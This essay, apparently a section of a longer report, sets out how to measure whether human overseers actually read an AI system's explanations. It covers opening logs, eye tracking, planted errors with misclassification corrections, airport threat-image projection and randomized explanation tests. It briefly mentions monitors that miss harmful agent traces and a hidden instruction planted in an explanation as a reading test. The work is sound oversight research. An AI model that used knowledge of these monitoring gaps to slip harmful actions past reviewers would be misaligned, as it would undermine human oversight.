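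Selective reading works less well when the sign of error that prompts it is often missing. People who read only when they disagree with an AI miss the mistakes they share with it, and people who read only flagged traces miss whatever the monitor overlooks. Random checks can reveal that a monitor is failing, though not quickly if its misses are rare. In the volume example, the monitor leaves 9,800 traces unflagged each day, two of which are harmful. A company that read 100 of the unflagged traces at random each day would find a harmful one about every seven weeks. If the monitor began to miss 200 harmful traces a day, the company would find about two a day.

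Reasons that nobody reads at the time can also help later, in an audit or an appeal. *Article 86* of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems play a part in decisions that significantly affect them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must allow people to challenge a decision effectively. Someone refused a loan has one decision to examine and a strong motive to do so, so experiments with busy doctors or paid online participants are weak evidence of whether she will read the reasons.

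Reading an AI's reasons after a decision offers more protection when the harm is reversible and the reasons still exist when someone asks for them. An appeal can reverse a refused loan, so a rule could reasonably require a bank to keep its AI's reasons on file. For hospitals, where a fatal dose can't be undone, it could reasonably require proof that someone considered the reasons before treatment.

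Trained overseers who answer for their decisions may also behave differently from participants in a study. In the research on insolvency, partners and managers were more likely than junior staff to open explanations of a system's recommendations, so experience and responsibility may lead people to check the advice. But in the research on professional pilots, telling some of them that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their errors.

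Overseers could be more or less attentive in real work than in experiments. Mistakes at work have consequences, which gives people a reason to check, but an overseer may go weeks without meeting a serious error. Experiments usually include many errors in a short session, and even then, Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they handled more requests. None of the experiments described so far followed trained, accountable overseers through months of mostly correct advice, the situation that the FDA's exemption and the AI Act will most often create.

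## How to measure whether overseers consult explanations

An organisation can measure whether its overseers read an AI's reasons during ordinary work. It will need several measures, because each one covers a different step in using those reasons and can be wrong in a different way.

| Measure | Step of use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opening log | Opening | People open an explanation but don't read it |
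| Time on screen | Attention, at most | People do something else while it is open |
| Gaze | Looking | People look without noticing or understanding |
| Questions about the content | Understanding | People guess, or read more because they expect questions |
| Planted items | Close reading | People read but miss the item, or notice it and say nothing |
| Changed decisions | Influence, if a comparison group sees no explanation | People who read and keep their decision look like people who didn't read |

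### What logs, gaze and questions can show

An opening log is most reliable when it records no opening. Openings are weaker evidence, as the clicks on the fairness dashboard showed.

The time an explanation stays on screen limits how much of it an overseer can read. An overseer who reads 240 words a minute and closes the explanation after five seconds has read at most about 20 words. If she leaves it open for two minutes, she may have read all of it or been doing something else.

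Gaze recordings can show whether an overseer looked at the explanation, as they did for the doctors in the sepsis simulation, but not whether she took it in. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe a flight experiment in which researchers put a Boeing 747-400's automation into a mode that would keep the plane from starting its descent on time. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing. Some of the nine may not have registered the label, while others may not have known what the mode would do. People also notice some changes out of the corner of an eye, which gaze recordings can miss.

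Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with other measures to find where performance fails. An evaluator can briefly hide a display and ask the pilot what it showed, ask how a mode works, and check whether the pilot takes the right action. They suggest that the right action may be the best evidence, because it requires every earlier step. This holds for a pilot who has to correct a mode, but not for an overseer who accepts good advice, because she can do so without reading anything.

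Questions about the content test understanding more directly. Verheyden and colleagues propose short questions that software can mark, such as whether a fairness score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. Asking people to rate their own understanding is a poor substitute, because such ratings correlated only weakly with test scores in the study (0.26). Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing. If a question has four options and 60 percent of overseers answer correctly, the share who knew the answer is about (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 47 percent.

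Testing people on explanations can change the behaviour being measured, because people who expect a test read more carefully. Spillner and colleagues raise this problem and a similar one with eye trackers, since people know they are wearing them.

Agreement rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. Like the share of permission requests that Claude Code users approved, this figure alone can't show how carefully anyone checked.

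### Correcting the count of planted items

A planted item works like a medical test in which reading is the condition to detect. The test makes errors in both directions, because readers can overlook the item and people who haven't read the explanation can report a problem by chance. Four shares describe the result:

- *h* is the share of planted items that people report;
- *c* is the share of explanations that people consult;
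- *d* is the chance that someone who consults an explanation notices and reports the item;
- *f* is the chance that someone who doesn't consult it reports a problem anyway.

Readers account for *cd* of the reports, and people who didn't read account for (1 − *c*)*f*. Adding them gives

*h* = *cd* + (1 − *c*)*f*.

Multiplying out the brackets gives *h* = *f* + *c*(*d* − *f*), and therefore

*c* = (*h* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

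Epidemiologists use the same algebra to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows that the formula fails when *d* equals *f*, because it divides by zero. In that case readers and non-readers are equally likely to report a problem, so the reports contain no information about reading.

In the student task, 87 percent of participants missed the hidden instruction, so *h* was 0.13. The instruction told people to abandon an answer that the AI agreed with, which they almost never did otherwise, so *f* was close to zero. Nobody measured *d*, so the table uses invented values to show how much the result depends on it.

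| Chance that a reader notices (*d*) | Share who consulted the explanation (*c*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 52% | 25% |
| 26% | 50% |
| 13% | 100% |

The result could therefore occur whether one person in eight read the explanation or everyone did. To narrow this down, researchers need a group that has to read the explanations. They could ask randomly chosen people to summarise each explanation before deciding, without mentioning that it might contain an error. In this group *c* is 1, so the share of items they report is *d*.

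People who have to summarize an explanation will probably read it more closely than people who choose to open it. If they notice 80 percent of the items and ordinary readers would notice 52 percent, the formula gives 16 percent consultation instead of 25. The corrected figure then measures careful reading, and someone who skims counts as only a fraction of a careful reader.

Researchers can estimate *f* in a similar way. For a planted instruction, *f* is the share of people who pick the instructed answer when they have no explanation to read. For a planted error that people have to report, the rate of false reports about unaltered explanations gives a rough estimate. Even a small *f* matters when *h* is low. If *f* were 5 percent, the 25 percent in the table would fall to 17 percent.

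Chance adds further uncertainty. If people would report 13 percent of items in the long run, the rate in a study of 200 items will usually fall between about 8 and 18 percent. With *d* at 52 percent, the estimated consultation rate then falls between 16 and 34 percent. If the estimate of *d* comes from only 50 items, the range widens to roughly 14 to 36 percent. It widens further when a few people supply all the data. If ten overseers see the 200 items, and some always read the explanations while others never do, the study has closer to ten independent observations than 200.

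Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn about the same problem in Covid-19 infection surveys. The usual correction treats the test's estimated error rates as known, and it often produces negative shares, as it does here whenever *h* is below *f*. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* adds that intervals based on a simple normal approximation perform poorly. The ranges above use that approximation, so they are good enough for planning a study but not for reporting its results.

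### False bombs in airport luggage

Airports have long used planted items to test screeners during real work. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), manufacturers were preparing X-ray machines that would insert fake weapons into images of luggage and record how each screener responded. The US Federal Aviation Administration could then use the records to judge how well security teams performed.

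Threat image projection adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the added image, so that it can't distract her from a real threat.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 fake threats and 728 screeners. The airport aimed to put a fake threat in 2.9 percent of bags, and the screeners knew about it. The researchers used the reliability of the scores to examine how many fake threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones.

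When the average screener caught fewer than 90 percent of the items, about 100 items per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. As screeners improved, their scores bunched near the maximum, and by the last six months reaching 0.7 took 189 items. Decisions that affect an individual need a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 in those last six months would have taken 728 items, more than any screener saw.

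Reliability for other numbers of items follows from a formula that fitted the airport's data well. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a test with 100 items has a reliability of 0.7, one with 20 items (*k* = 0.2) has a reliability of only about 0.32. An organisation that plants 20 errors per overseer could learn something about the team, but it shouldn't judge overseers by their individual scores.

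Scores on fake threats also predicted performance with real objects. The airport ran nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security in their bags, and screeners found the items in 79 percent of them. A screener whose score on fake threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of fake threats than of real objects, so a score of 90 percent doesn't mean that a screener would find 90 percent of real weapons. The records also lacked usable data on false alarms, so we can't tell whether screeners who caught more threats were better at recognizing them or just flagged more bags.

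Some fakes are easier to catch because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images from an airport where about one planted threat in six looked artificial. Bombs that lay at odd angles to their surroundings were easier to find. The effect on the airport's figures was small. The researchers estimate that if no threats had looked misaligned, screeners would have missed 12.8 percent of them instead of 11.7. Errors planted in text could be much more conspicuous, for instance if their style differs from the AI's.

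The EDPS recommends threat image projection as a model for keeping people alert when they oversee automated decisions. But a screener has to look at the X-ray to do her job, whereas an overseer can often judge a case without the AI's explanation. Planting errors in the AI's recommendations, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, tests whether the overseer stops bad advice, but she may catch every error from the case file alone. An organisation should therefore also plant errors in the explanations, to test whether she reads them.

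Planting items also changes what people do. People are more likely to miss rare things, and fake threats are used partly to make threats less rare. Overseers who know that 3 percent of explanations contain an error will probably read more of them. That is good for oversight, but the results won't measure how much people read in an organisation that plants nothing.

### Testing whether explanations change decisions

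Measuring whether an explanation influences decisions requires an experiment. Researchers can randomly assign each case one of three versions: the true explanation, no explanation, or an explanation from another case with the same recommendation. They should include both correct and incorrect advice. The swapped explanation should come from a similar case, because an explanation that contradicts obvious facts, such as one describing a 30-year-old when the patient is 74, is a planted error.

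The invented acceptance rates below show two ways in which explanations might have an effect.

| | Advice | True | Withheld | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People respond to the content | Correct | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| | Incorrect | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| People respond to having any explanation | Correct | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| | Incorrect | 60% | 50% | 60% |

If the researchers had tested only correct advice, without the swapped explanations, the two patterns would have looked identical, with acceptance rising from 80 to 90 percent in both.

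*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Some saw heat maps of the words that most influenced the AI, which raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (uncertainty range 7 to 13) compared with no explanation. Heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so the ranges overlapped. Without the random heat maps, the researchers might have credited the whole gain to the content of the explanations.

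Such experiments need many decisions. To compare acceptance rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of decisions in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If true explanations cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 80 to 75 percent, researchers need 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 decisions per group, to detect the difference. Detecting a fall from 80 to 60 percent would take about 80 per group. Many experiments on explanations were too small to detect a five-point effect.

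Collecting those decisions during normal work would be slow. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, getting 1,090 decisions on wrong advice takes 10,900 cases for each version of the explanation, or 32,700 in all. It would also mean giving misleading explanations to people deciding real cases. Researchers can avoid both problems by using past cases with known outcomes and selecting as many wrong recommendations as they need. But overseers may behave differently when nothing is at stake, and may become more suspicious if half the advice is wrong. Each overseer should see all three versions, each on different cases, so that differences between overseers don't distort the comparison.

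### How much could an explanation help?

An experiment may find no benefit because people ignored the explanation or because the explanation had nothing to add. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by calculating the value of the information. They compare real decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker, who makes the best possible use of whatever she knows. In an invented example, an AI is right about 90 percent of cases and each correct decision scores 1 point:

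- **Room for improvement.** Accepting every recommendation scores 0.90 on average. Perfect use of the case files would score 0.97, so studying individual cases can add at most 0.07.
- **What people have not already used.** An ideal decision-maker who knew only what the overseers decided without explanations could score 0.94. That leaves 0.03 for explanations to help people find.
- **What the explanation achieves.** In a randomised test, the overseers score 0.92 without explanations and 0.93 with them, a gain of 0.01.

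The explanations produced a gain of 0.01, a third of the possible 0.03. The same gain would look much worse if 0.07 had been possible, and no explanation could have helped if the overseers' decisions had already reflected everything in the files.

An AI's explanation is computed from its inputs and output, so an ideal decision-maker with the same inputs could work out everything in it. The explanation can help only because real people overlook things. Guo and colleagues use this to dispute Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. An explanation that gives no information about the answer could still help, for example by showing that the AI is unreliable on this kind of case and prompting the overseer to use her own knowledge.

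The method suggests that most of the explanations for beer and book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The fact that the explanations didn't raise accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people ignored them. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers could have learned how little information the explanations added by running a pilot study without them.

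Two related papers apply the idea to other parts of the decision. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes a way to find information that was available to people but didn't appear to affect their decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) also calculates the value of AI output for individual cases, which could show which cases an overseer had most to gain from reviewing again. These methods can't show whether people read something, since an overseer may have read a useful fact and wrongly dismissed it.

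### A protocol for one team

Suppose ten officers each check an AI's recommendations on 30 benefit claims a day. They could measure their use of explanations as follows.

1. **Check that the explanations could help.** Before starting, the organisation has officers judge past claims without explanations and calculates how much useful information they miss.
2. **Record a first judgement.** The officer enters her own decision before she sees the AI's. The EDPS suggests this for work that isn't urgent. Because it may change how she uses the explanation, the software asks for it on a random half of claims.
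3. **Log openings.** The explanation sits behind a clearly labelled button, and the software records when she opens and closes it.
4. **Plant items.** In 3 percent of claims, the software changes one fact in the explanation so that it contradicts the file, such as savings of £20,000 instead of £2,000. The errors appear at different points in the text, in easy and hard claims, and whether or not the AI agrees with the officer.
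5. **Measure how often readers notice.** For some other claims, the officer has to summarise the explanation before deciding. The software plants 50 errors among these.
6. **Ask about the content.** After a few randomly chosen decisions, the software hides the explanation and asks one question about it.
7. **Test influence separately.** The officers decide past claims with true, withheld and swapped explanations.
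8. **Collect ratings last.** Officers say how useful they found individual explanations and how often they think they opened them.

At nine planted items a day, the team would reach 200 in just over four weeks. Suppose that by then the officers have opened 40 percent of the explanations and reported 13 percent of the planted items, compared with 52 percent when they had to write a summary. If false reports are negligible, they consulted about 25 percent of the explanations (13/52), or five of every eight they opened.

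Officers who read only some of the explanations might still rate them 4 out of 5, and the rating could be reasonable if they read the ones that mattered. Their first judgements help to check this by showing whether they read selectively, mostly when the AI disagrees with them. The test on past claims can show how many errors get through when an officer and the AI make the same mistake.

Ten officers are too few to correlate each officer's average rating with her behaviour, because the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Their individual scores would also be very unreliable, with only 20 planted items each. Comparing claims within each officer's work is more informative, and can show whether she spends longer on the explanations she rates as useful or catches more of the errors in them. Her estimate of how often she opened explanations can be compared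 directly with the log, since both concern the same behaviour.

### Planting errors safely

A planted error could cause a wrong decision about a real person. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises EU institutions to plant anomalies regularly and record how accurately and quickly operators respond, but only when the anomalies don't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance. The airport procedure may meet that condition because, as soon as the officer decides, the software reveals the false fact, shows the true explanation and asks her to decide again before the decision takes effect.

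Planting an error in an explanation and then correcting it works for benefit claims, where the decision can wait another minute. A doctor choosing a dose of noradrenaline might act on the false fact before the correction appeared, so hospitals should plant errors only in simulations.

Planted errors can also do harm by making officers distrust explanations. An officer who has just caught three false facts may dismiss a true but surprising one. The organisation should therefore track how often officers reject correct advice, and stop planting errors if the rate rises. Buser and colleagues note that airport screeners who only ever meet fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine confirms that it contains no fake. Officers might likewise relax after finding the planted error and miss a real one.

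The organisation will have to deceive its staff about individual cases, but it can tell them in advance that it plants errors. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a similar exercise, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to check that human review is meaningful.

### Privacy and clicks for the log

Records that show whether an officer reads explanations also show how fast she works and when she takes a break. Gaze recordings are more intrusive, and an employer might be tempted to use them to infer tiredness or mood. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions in high-risk contexts but allows those that infer physical states such as fatigue. They ask which category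 covers fatigue that is a symptom of depression. An organisation can avoid most of these problems by using planted items and logs of which explanations are opened for everyday work, and keeping eye trackers for simulations with volunteers. It can also report results for the team as a whole, delete individual records after analysis, and keep them away from managers who decide on pay.

The records will also be more accurate if managers can't see them. Officers who believe that their employer counts openings can open every explanation and close it again, and the log would then show perfect consultation. A rise in openings is suspicious if most last only a second or two and officers report no more planted items than before. A minimum viewing time wouldn't solve the problem, because people can wait without reading.

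Planted items are harder to pass by clicking without reading, but officers can learn to search for them. An officer who only compares numbers in the explanation with numbers in the file will catch false savings figures without considering whether the AI's reasons make sense. Varying the errors helps, for instance by sometimes planting a reason that is true but irrelevant to the claim.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake threats. Rewarding or penalising officers in the same way would tempt them more to hunt for planted errors, and would be based on unreliable individual scores. The EDPS recommends responding to failures by reviewing what went wrong in the system rather than looking for someone to blame. If most of the team misses errors near the end of an explanation, the explanation is probably too long or the officers have too many claims.

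These tests take far more resources than a checklist that covers whether overseers have had training and whether a stop button exists. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that the tests need people with experience in behavioural research, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has established how often to repeat them. They suggest that organisations might start with a checklist and add tests where its results are unclear. For explanations, an easy first step is to log how often officers open them. If officers open only 2 percent, the organisation can tell that most go unread without planting 200 errors.
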